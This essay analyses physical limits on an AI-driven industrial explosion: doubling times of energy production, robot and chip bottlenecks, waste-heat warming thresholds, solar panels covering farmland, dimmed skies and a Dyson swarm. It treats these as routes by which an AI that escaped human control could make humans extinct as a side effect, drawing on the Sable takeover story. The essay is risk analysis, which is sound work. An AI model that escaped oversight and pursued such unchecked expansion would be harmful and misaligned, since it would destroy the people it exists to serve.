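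The system exists only on paper, and some of its parts may not work as planned. For example, researchers have run one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder also relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude to help design the system, size its factories and estimate how long they would take to build.

Still, the result doesn't depend much on unusually light factories. With as much machinery as today's industry uses, the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage could double in 32 days instead of 13, before counting delays. Even with twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stays below about a month.

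Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out at around 100 TW, five times humanity's present energy use. An AI could extract more iodine from seawater but would probably have to find a design without caesium.

Nine days is still far longer than the hour that Sable's machines need to copy themselves in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they don't have to send electricity anywhere. Binder thinks very small machines might double their energy supply in several days if they did everything on the spot, but would need weeks if they had to store power and move it across a country. He leaves out fusion, which Sable uses, because he considers it speculative and probably slow to build.

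If energy production doubled every 16 days, it would grow from 20 TW to 1 PW in about three months, so the extinction scenario does not require hourly doubling.

### Chips, gearboxes and weak links

These doubling times of 9 to 23 days are for energy production alone. Binder doesn't expect mining or smelting to slow growth much, but thinks making vehicles, robots and chips might. These products need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and he finds them harder to analyse from first principles.

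One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult, but doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chip production makes up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity, though he hadn't studied the question in detail. Chip production could still be a bottleneck despite its small share of the total cost, because other industries may depend on it.

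Robots also have bottlenecks. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but few of the robots could do useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

A humanoid also needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The entire world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

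Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Even with the urgency of the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. But Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the expansion, and they mostly ignore robots building robots, so their estimate applies to the period before an industrial explosion gets going.

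In the second half of 2026, that period had barely begun. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July Tesla was still installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid, and that Elon Musk told analysts "there is no existing supply chain" for it. The Chinese company Unitree, which makes more humanoids than any other company, was selling a child-sized model for around $13,500. Robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they were far from being able to build a chip factory.

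The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make a more general argument about bottlenecks. They treat the tasks in an economy as "weak links", so that a shortage of one limits the whole however plentiful the others are. In a simple case with two tasks, A and B, output Y follows the rule

1/Y = 1/A + 1/B.

If tasks A and B are each done at a rate of 10, output is 5. If machines raise A to a million while people keep doing B at the old rate, output rises only to just under 10. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, after machines take over the last tasks.

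Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. He and Jones and Tonetti agree that full automation would remove the limit, so they disagree largely about when, or whether, it will happen. A superintelligence that outperformed people at engineering would be unusually well placed to automate the remaining tasks, and it wouldn't need to automate babysitting or legal work to build more machines.

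### Adoption, rules and experiments

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, even if AI research goes very fast. They cite electricity, which did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

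Dangerous applications take even longer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars spent more than two decades improving through similar practice because each round of testing had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much practical knowledge exists only inside organisations, and that drug trials and economic policies require experiments on people that societies shouldn't rush.

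The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that the speed of progress is strictly limited. Binder accepts that adoption takes time but thinks this would delay the explosion by only a few years. He likewise doubts that one country's ban on the robots could last, because another country would allow them and become far richer.

In scenarios of side-effect extinction, most of these obstacles matter only while people are in charge. They could give humanity years to notice a dangerous AI and stop it, which is a reason for hope. But an AI that had escaped human control and was building its own factories wouldn't have to persuade managers, retrain staff or wait for permits, and it might accept accidents that no car company could.

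Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that premise. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control.

Some physical delays would remain even for an AI that ignored every rule. Concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to reach a good yield. The most direct way to test whether a battery catalyst lasts a year is to run it for a year. A superintelligence could run many experiments at once and learn more from each, but it couldn't skip all of them. Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Six months of construction would only modestly slow an industry that would otherwise double every two years, but an industry that needed six months to build each new plant could hardly double every two weeks.

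### Possible and likely

Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The complaint is largely right, because the calculations assume machines that can already do all the necessary work and give no probability that anyone will build them. Binder concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, though he considers that a claim about technology, not economics.

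In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds of explosive growth this century. They defined explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year, which would double economic output in less than three years. They warned against high confidence because the prediction applies economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

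An industrial explosion would also need somebody who wanted that much industry. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy doubled every month. Another told him to imagine covering an alien planet with automated factories, which could keep doubling whether or not the planet's native animals wanted the products. The first replied that he had been asking about a world in which humans keep control.

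## Could fusion and other power plants overheat the Earth?

Machines that used about 500 times as much energy as humanity does now, an increase of nine doublings, could warm the Earth by 6 °C with their heat alone. Yudkowsky has this warming in mind when he says that with enough fusion plants and computing centres "the humans get cooked", a remark from the podcast Hard Fork quoted in Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots*. It is separate from the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide, so even a fusion reactor that emitted no gases would contribute to it.

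### Where the energy goes

Almost every use of energy ends in heat. A power station that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity releases the other 60 percent as heat at the plant, through a cooling tower or into a river. The electricity becomes heat soon after, when it is used. A processor warms the air around it, and a train heats its brakes when it stops. Small amounts of energy stay stored in products such as aluminium or escape into space as light.

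More efficient machines reduce heating only if their owner then uses less energy. A better chip, for example, does more calculations with each joule, but the joule still turns into heat.

The Earth loses heat by radiating infrared light into space. A hotter surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If power plants add heat, the surface warms until the extra radiation carries that heat away. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, if energy use kept growing as it was, in less than two hundred years people would be producing heat comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun.

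### The balance equation

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, asked how long a civilisation on any Earth-like planet could keep increasing its energy use. They started from a balance between the heat entering and leaving an average square metre of the surface:

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

*S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. *A* is the fraction that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The formula divides by four because the Earth catches sunlight over the area of a disc but spreads it over a sphere with four times that area. The Earth therefore absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. *Q* is the waste heat from machines.

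On the right, *T* is the surface temperature, *σ* is a physical constant, and *τ* accounts for the greenhouse effect. At today's average of 288 K, or 15 °C, the surface radiates about 390 watts per square metre, and a net 61 percent of that gets away. If the atmosphere stays the same, the warming depends only on how large the waste heat is compared with the absorbed sunlight:

warming = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

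Humanity uses 20 TW of power. Spread over the whole planet, the heat this releases comes to 0.04 watts per square metre and warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The extra greenhouse gases in the air have an effect nearly 70 times as large, 2.7 watts per square metre. Waste heat is a negligible part of present climate change, although it already matters inside some large cities.

We can also use the equation to find the power that would cause 12 °C of warming. The surface would be 4.2 percent hotter, at 300 K instead of 288 K, so it would radiate 17.7 percent more. That is an extra 42 watts per square metre (17.7 percent of 238). Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, it comes to about 21,500 TW.

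The next table does this for four temperatures. Balbi and Lingam use 6 °C and 42 °C of warming as thresholds. They also discuss 12 °C, a limit proposed by earlier researchers, but think it may be too high because ecosystems could collapse with less warming. The last row is the boiling point of water at sea level. The powers, doublings and times are this report's own calculations, starting from 20 TW.

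| Warming | Average surface temperature | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Power | Doublings | Time if power doubles every year | Time if power doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 21 °C | 20 | 10,000 TW | 9 | 9 years | 18 weeks |
| 12 °C | 27 °C | 42 | 21,500 TW | 10 | 10 years | 20 weeks |
| 42 °C | 57 °C | 172 | 88,000 TW | 12 | 12 years | 24 weeks |
| 85 °C | 100 °C | 432 | 220,000 TW | 13 to 14 | 13 to 14 years | 27 weeks |

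Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). Their consumption would have to double between 17 and 18 times before their heat alone warmed the planet by 6 °C.

### What each temperature would do

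The 6 °C threshold comes from a 2018 study by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw, who simulated how the loss of one species can drive others that depend on it to extinction. They concluded that about 6 °C of rapid warming might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Some of the mass extinctions in the fossil record coincided with temperature changes of around 10 °C.

At 12 °C of warming, the danger is direct heat stress. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Someone in those conditions overheats and dies within hours, even in the shade with plenty to drink. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed in 2010 that this much warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals.

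Warming of 42 °C would raise Earth's average temperature to 57 °C and start what climate scientists call a *moist greenhouse*. So much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that sunlight breaks it apart and the hydrogen escapes, and over a very long time the planet loses its oceans. Balbi and Lingam chose this threshold because it would apply to any life that needs liquid water. People would have almost nowhere to survive outdoors at that temperature, long before the oceans were gone.

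None of the three is an estimate of when the last human dies. Even with 12 °C of warming, mountains and polar coasts could remain bearable, and people with electricity could cool buildings. But only two more doublings of heat output would raise the warming from 12 °C to 42 °C.

Exponential growth also keeps the warning signs small until late. Machines using 1,000 TW, fifty times humanity's present power use, would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 °C. Fewer than four doublings later, the warming would reach 6 °C.

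### Slower oceans, stronger feedbacks

The table gives the temperatures at which the Earth would eventually settle. Seawater takes time to heat, so actual warming would lag behind these figures if power doubled every two weeks. Warming the top 70 metres of the ocean by 6 °C takes about 6 × 10²³ joules, roughly two years' output from 10,000 TW of power plants. If the number of plants kept doubling every two weeks, they would deliver that much heat after about 28 weeks instead of 18. By then there would be enough plants to eventually heat the surface past 100 °C. Land and air would warm sooner than the sea.

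Warming would also change the atmosphere and the Earth's surface, which the equation does not include. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre. Climate scientists' best estimate is that this would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C, while the equation gives 1.2 °C. If real warming exceeded the equation's result by the same factor throughout, 6 °C of warming would take only about 4,000 TW.

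Balbi and Lingam say that their formula probably underestimates warming. They compared it with climate simulations by Mark Flanner, who assumed that waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe would reach 1.2 watts per square metre by 2100. He found that those regions would warm by 0.44 to 0.54 °C, whereas the formula gives 0.36 °C.

These corrections make little difference if the industry keeps doubling. If each watt caused two and a half times as much warming, the machines would reach the same temperature between one and two doublings sooner. If only a tenth of the energy turned into heat, which no known technology comes near, they would need between three and four more doublings.

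One result in the paper looks wrong. Balbi and Lingam put the maximum power of a planet-bound civilisation at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. That is about 300 to 1,000 TW, but by their own equation even 1,000 TW would warm the Earth by only 0.6 °C. They probably mixed up their units, because leaving the habitable range of sunlight in multiples of what the Earth receives, instead of converting it to watts, gives exactly the limits they report.

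### Solar panels heat the Earth much less

The table applies to energy that would otherwise have stayed in fuel, such as deuterium, uranium or coal. Sunlight that reaches the ground turns into heat whether or not it passes through a solar panel and a computer first. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar power "thermodynamically safe".

Solar panels add some heat because they are usually darker than the ground under them and absorb light that would have gone back into space. In Balbi and Lingam's model, this adds at most about 30 percent as much heat as a fuel-burning plant of the same power. If perfectly black panels covered the entire Earth, oceans included, they would absorb another 102 watts per square metre and warm the surface by about 27 °C. That would be catastrophic, but no number of panels on the ground could heat the surface to the boiling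 point of water. Sunlight that an AI collected in orbit and beamed down would add heat in the same way as fusion.

The last column of the table is weak because its two-week doubling time comes from Binder's calculations for a thin solar film, and no comparable calculation exists for fusion reactors. An AI that used the film to expand as fast as Binder thinks possible would run out of land long before it added 172 watts of heat to every square metre of the planet. To overheat the Earth in half a year, it would need to build reactors about as quickly as it could build the film.

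### The Kelvin limit

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, found that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years if energy demand grows at 15 percent a year. They named this point the "Kelvin limit". Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Smith is at the rocket company Blue Origin.

If demand grows steadily, it reaches a given limit in *k*/*r* years, where *r* is the annual growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which demand must grow. For the Kelvin limit, *k* is 10.0, so demand would reach it in 67 years at a growth rate of 15% a year and in 1,000 years at 1%.

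The coefficient of 10.0 implies that the Earth starts at about 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature it would have without a greenhouse effect. Nachtrieb and Smith therefore include 33 degrees of warming that has already happened. If we start from the real average of 15 °C, the required power falls from about 440,000 TW to 220,000 TW, and the time falls from 67 years to 62.

The growth rate matters much more. Nachtrieb and Smith based their rate of 15 percent a year on the recent growth of data centres, which used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. But they got 67 years by applying that rate to all human energy use, starting today. If only data centres grew this fast, from their 2025 level, they would take about 106 years to reach the same limit.

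*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that 67 years is an upper bound on human survival because the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100 °C. At the same growth rate, the formula in the table gives 12 °C of warming after about 47 years.

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, made a similar calculation with energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century, which is roughly the historical rate. He added 33 degrees at the end to account for the greenhouse effect, and found that the surface would reach 100 °C in just over 400 years. By his method, reaching that temperature would take about 260,000 TW. The three calculations treat the greenhouse effect differently, but their results agree to within about a factor of two.

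### Would the oceans boil?

Boiling the oceans takes far more energy than making the Earth unlivable. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Deep seawater is typically a few degrees above freezing. Heating a kilogram of it to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. The total for the oceans is roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules, about six million times the energy humanity uses in a year.

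Each cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that fusing all of it in the oceans would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to boil the oceans away some 4,000 times. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable's reactors fuse ordinary hydrogen with boron instead. Boron is much scarcer, but the amount dissolved in the sea would still be enough to boil it away about a hundred times.

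Time is a bigger obstacle than fuel. Power plants producing 220,000 TW would need about 580 years to supply the 4 × 10²⁷ joules needed to boil the oceans, even if no heat escaped into space. Most of it would escape, because a surface at 100 °C would radiate the plants' heat as fast as they produced it. To boil the oceans within a century, an AI would have to put about 1.3 million TW into the water, which would take 16 doublings from today's power. Boiling them within a decade would take 19 doublings.

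Even at a surface temperature of 100 °C, only about the top ten metres of the oceans would evaporate. Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it, and every metre of ocean that evaporates makes the atmosphere heavier. If all the oceans were in the air, the surface pressure would be around 270 times what it is now, and keeping the water as vapour would require temperatures of several hundred degrees.

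Sable's burst of extra power from boiling the oceans is consistent with physics. As long as there is cold water left to heat, reactors can produce far more power than the planet can radiate away. But the machines would have to work under crushing pressure, in steam at least as hot as a kitchen oven.

Humans would die out before the oceans boiled. Heating the top 70 metres of the ocean by 12 °C takes about one three-thousandth of the energy needed to boil all the water, so "boiling the oceans" is a poor guide to how much industry would be lethal. A sceptic who shows that an AI is unlikely to boil the oceans has not shown that it is unlikely to use a lethal amount of energy.

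### Fusion does not work yet

No fusion plant supplies electricity. Scientists have achieved *scientific breakeven*, in which the fuel releases more energy than they put into it, but a power plant must also run continuously and power all its own equipment. The industry is optimistic. Altman, who chairs the fusion company Helion and is one of its main investors, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that "fusion's gonna work" within a few years (Fortune, 2025). Another company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, was then planning to complete its SPARC test machine in 2026.

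Binder's more specific reason for doubt is that nuclear plants are big. Engineers have understood the physics of fission for decades, but fission reactors still take years to build, and he expects fusion reactors to take longer. At a doubling time of one year, an AI would have to design, build and start up each generation of reactors within months.

Without fusion, the heat scenario becomes much harder. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates of all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 6.4 × 10²³ joules, enough to run 10,000 TW of power plants for only two years. (Burning the coal would warm the Earth far more through carbon dioxide than through waste heat.)

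However, that figure assumes today's reactors, which use less than 1 percent of mined uranium. Breeder reactors convert the rest into usable fuel, and engineers have already built several. Seawater also contains about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium. An AI that could extract and completely fission all of it could run 10,000 TW of plants for about a thousand years. Nobody has extracted seawater uranium on close to this scale, and doing so would mean filtering a large part of the ocean. All this uranium holds less than a tenth of the energy needed to boil the oceans, but the heat from the plants would still endanger people.

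The doubts about fusion are a good reason to distrust timetables of weeks or months, but they are less reassuring over decades. We know from the Sun that fusion releases energy, and the remaining problem is engineering, which a superintelligence would by definition be better at than we are.

### Computers prefer the cold

An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible might have its own reason to keep the Earth cool. The *Landauer limit*, which Zhu and Zhu discuss, is the least energy that a computer can spend on erasing one bit of information:

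*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 15 °C the limit is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and real computers use many times more. Because the limit is proportional to temperature, a computer at 30 K could in principle erase almost ten times as many bits per joule as one at 288 K.

But warming the Earth reduces the efficiency of computing relatively little. Heating the surface from 15 °C to 100 °C raises the minimum energy per bit by 30 percent, while the power available to run computers rises 11,000-fold over the same range of the table. For a power plant whose hot side is at 900 K, the highest efficiency that thermodynamics allows also falls, from 68 percent to 59 percent. An AI that weighed only these two losses against the extra power would accept the heat.

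Refrigerating the computers wouldn't save energy, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy moving their heat to the warmer surroundings as the colder computers saved. To benefit, the AI would have to put its machines somewhere already cold, such as deep space.

Cold machines also get rid of heat very slowly. A surface at 30 K radiates about 8,500 times less heat than one at 288 K, so even with a tenfold energy saving per bit, each square metre of radiator would support nearly 900 times less computing. The Landauer limit therefore gives an AI a strong reason to stay cold only if it is short of fuel and in no hurry, and an AI that wanted results soon would run hot.

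A more practical limit is that chips fail if they get too hot, and cooling them becomes harder as their surroundings warm. An AI could well stop for this reason before the surface reached 100 °C. It would be much less likely to stop at 12 °C of warming, since liquid-cooled electronics can work in conditions that would kill a person.

### Stopping, or leaving

Murphy doesn't expect the Earth to reach these temperatures. He uses waste heat to show that growth has to end, and he thinks the world economy is unlikely ever to grow enough for waste heat to become a real concern. He expects energy use to level off or decline within decades or a few centuries, because population growth will end, fossil fuels will run down, and the growth of energy use has already been slowing for 50 years.

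These are good reasons to expect a human economy to stop in time. They apply less to an industry that builds its own workers and doesn't run on oil. Nachtrieb and Smith also list things that could slow the growth of AI's demand for power, such as expensive electricity and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Those are problems for companies that sell AI services, but they would hardly affect a superintelligence that had taken over its own power supply.

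Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will offset its own heat by making everything else more efficient. That might work for a while, but even eliminating all of humanity's present energy use would offset only 0.2 percent of the power that causes 6 °C of warming.

Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing: it dies out, it stops growing, or it moves its industry into space. The third possibility is the most serious objection to the heat scenario. Even 220,000 TW is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI seeking as much energy as possible would find nearly all of it away from the Earth. If it could build in space early enough, it might never need more than a few thousand terawatts on the ground.

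Whether it would be early enough depends on how hard building in space is. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions the common claim that a Dyson swarm would follow within a few years of AI taking over AI research, and calls for more thought about what building one involves. Cooling is one difficulty, because objects in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation. Zhu and Zhu expect large computing clusters in orbit to need radiators covering several square kilometres. Getting rid of 10,000 TW at 57 °C would take flat radiators about the size of Australia, emitting heat from both sides.

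If sceptics about space industry are right, overheating is more likely, because an AI that could not leave Earth quickly would have more reason to keep building on the ground. The risk from waste heat would be greatest if the AI were very good at building reactors but rather bad at building rockets.

An AI could also run more reactors without further warming the Earth by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and shades in space as ways to offset waste heat. A shade that stopped about 9 percent of sunlight would cancel the warming from 10,000 TW. If the AI blocked all sunlight, it could run about 120,000 TW of power plants with the surface no warmer than it is today, but no vegetation would grow in the dark.

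## Could an AI take the sunlight and land that life needs?

An AI that covered the land with solar panels would starve people before it overheated them, because panels and crops compete for large areas of sunlit land. An AI could also shade crops with machines in the air or collectors around the Sun.

### Panels on the land

Binder's plastic solar film delivers about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, averaged over day and night. At that rate, film on all 149 million square kilometres of land would deliver about 6 PW, or 300 times humanity's present energy use. This is an overestimate, because it assumes that Siberia and Antarctica get as much sunshine as a desert.

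| Power | Doublings from today | Land covered | Comparable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 2.3 | 2.5 million km² | Algeria |
| 370 TW | 4.2 | 9.2 million km² | The Sahara |
| 1,100 TW | 5.8 | 28 million km² | All desert, bare rock and other barren land |
| 6,000 TW | 8.2 | 149 million km² | All land |

An AI that started with the deserts could leave farms alone for nearly six doublings of its power. It would then cover everything else in less than two and a half more. If its power doubled every year, farming would become impossible about two and a half years after the AI first took farmland. If it doubled every 16 days, as Binder's 1,000-kilometre grid might, this would take less than six weeks. The world's grain stocks would feed people for three or four months.

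An AI trying to grow quickly might not put its first solar panels in deserts, because long power lines slow growth. In Binder's design with storage, the energy payback time rises from about 4 days on site to 28 days if the factories are 3,000 kilometres away. Panels would therefore go up near factories. Farmland would be more at risk if the AI expanded existing factories, many of which are close to farms, than if it built new ones in the desert.

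After iodine and caesium, tin would run short at around 500 TW, and copper at around 1,100 TW, when the film covered about a fifth of the land. Film on all land would need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known reserves are just under 1 billion tonnes, and all identified resources come to only 1.5 billion. Binder's own table therefore contradicts his statement that copper would become a limit only once most of the land was covered.

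These limits are fairly soft. Reserves include only what miners could profitably extract from known deposits today. Aluminium can replace copper in cables, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. If the limits did hold, they would matter a great deal, because an expansion that stopped at 1 PW could fit in the deserts.

The panels would also warm the planet. In Balbi and Lingam's model, generating 6 PW of solar power would cause at most about 1 °C of warming. If the film absorbed an extra fifth of the sunlight falling on it, compared with bare ground, the warming would be about 3.5 °C. Both figures are below the 6 °C at which ecosystems might collapse, but the panels would have replaced all the fields by then.

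Some people could still survive a famine on this scale. Panels on land wouldn't shade the sea, so people could fish until the AI put floating panels there too.

### A dimmer sky

The microscopic factories in the Sable story take their carbon from the air. Enough of them floating overhead would block sunlight, as smoke does.

Past volcanic eruptions show how sensitive harvests are to reduced sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C and caused no famine. The much larger eruption of Tambora in 1815 probably cooled it by less than 1 °C, but summer frosts and heavy rain ruined harvests in New England and western Europe the next year.

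Nuclear war could do far more damage, because burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate and crop models to estimate how much food the world could still produce after such a war. In the smallest war they modeled, 5 million tonnes of soot cut the world's calorie production by 7 percent. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia produced 150 million tonnes of soot and cut calorie production by about 90 percent within three to four years. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die. Much of the crop loss comes from cold, which shortens the growing season and can kill a crop in a single night.

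Those 150 million tonnes, spread evenly over the Earth, come to 0.3 grams per square metre. The air above each square metre contains nearly 2 kilograms of carbon, which is enough to make machines that could darken the sky. Soot falls out of the atmosphere within about a decade, but machines that replaced themselves could stay up indefinitely, outlasting any food store.

Why an AI would do this is less clear. Collectors in the air catch the same sunlight as panels on the ground, but they also have to stay aloft and send their power somewhere. An AI might have a better reason if it wanted to cool the surface so that it could run more reactors.

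Even perfect collectors covering the whole Earth could capture only the sunlight it intercepts, about 174 PW. Nachtrieb and Smith call this limit the "Solar Ceiling". Energy use would reach it after 13 more doublings. The Sun emits over two billion times as much, enough for another 31 doublings. At their growth rate of 15 percent a year, demand would reach the Solar Ceiling in about 60 years and the Sun's whole output in about 204.

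### Data centres in orbit

Companies want to put computers in space, where solar panels can work almost continuously. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio frequencies in the United States, approved SpaceX's request to launch one million satellites as data centres. Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the company must launch the first by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, lists nine companies with such plans, five of them American.

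The foundation and the American Astronomical Society raised concerns about the launches, satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and the night sky. The FCC replied that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

The approval shows that industry finds orbit attractive for ordinary commercial reasons, not that anyone can build the system. SpaceX can meet the first deadline by launching a single satellite in the next seven years.

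The satellites would hardly affect sunlight on the ground. They would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Even if each were a solid 75-metre square, and all one million were between the Earth and the Sun at once, they would block one part in 23,000 of the Earth's sunlight. Many would follow the line between day and night, where they would block even less. Blocking 10 percent of the Earth's sunlight would take more than two billion of them.

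### Taking Mercury apart

To capture most of the Sun's light, an AI would need a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the best-known plan for building one in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper mainly about how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. Launching probes to those galaxies would take a lot of energy, so they worked out how to get it by dismantling Mercury to build the collectors.

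Their machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power drives electromagnetic catapults that throw rock into space, and the rest goes into refining the material or is lost. Half the rock becomes mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines, which beam power back to the planet. The collectors turn a third of the light they catch into usable power.

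Launching a kilogram from Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the first square kilometre of panels can power the launch of enough material for about 136 square kilometres of collectors a year. Each collector then takes five years to make and move into orbit. Growth comes in five-year steps at first, but later the total doubles about every eight months. Mercury is used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

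Heat is the main problem with this timetable. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that if machines sent the Sun's entire output to Mercury, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000 K, and the planet's rock melts at about 2,000 K. By the same calculation, lifting all of Mercury into space would take roughly 850 years if the AI kept the surface at 2,000 K, and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 K.

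But the swarm doesn't need all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg divided half the planet's mass by the area to be covered and got collectors as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They thought the real design would probably be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. Enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about a thousandth as much as the planet. Even with the surface at 1,000 K, machines could launch that much in about 22 years. The asteroid belt also contains several times as much material as the film needs, and its many small bodies would be easier to keep cool. The objection is therefore much stronger against dismantling Mercury in 31 years than against building a swarm within decades.

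In *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere*, Jack Smith (2022) describes a slower project based on Mars. Within fifty years, its collectors would match the power that humanity used in 2019, which is about a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output. The gap between the two plans comes largely from the share of output that the machines put into making more machines.

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method *exploratory engineering*, which means working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. Epoch AI points out that this has sometimes worked well. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch admits it picked successful examples, and Tsiolkovsky's calculation gave no reliable date for the first launch.

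### When the Earth would go dark

The simplest estimate of a swarm's effect on the Earth assumes that our sunlight falls in proportion to Mercury's remaining mass. On that assumption, we would notice almost nothing for about 27 years. Sunlight would fall by a few percent in the next year and disappear by the end of year 31.

This estimate is too early, because Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors reach their orbits five years after machines mine the material. The change would become noticeable in about year 32, and the swarm would be complete in about year 36. People would have more warning, but the final decline would be just as fast.

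The collectors might also get in each other's way. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives a formula for collectors in random orbits. If their total area is *A* and they orbit at distance *R* from the Sun, the fraction of sunlight they catch is

1 − e^(−*A*/4π*R*²).

If the collectors' orbits are uncoordinated and their total area equals that of a sphere around the Sun, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, they catch 63 percent of the light and the rest gets past. To block nearly all the light, the AI would have to coordinate the orbits or build several times as many collectors.

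A swarm that blocked out the Sun could still leave the Earth warm, because it would have to radiate away its waste heat. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would settle at around 630 K and glow in the infrared. If it used all the power itself, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but in a form that plants can't use for photosynthesis, so crops would die.

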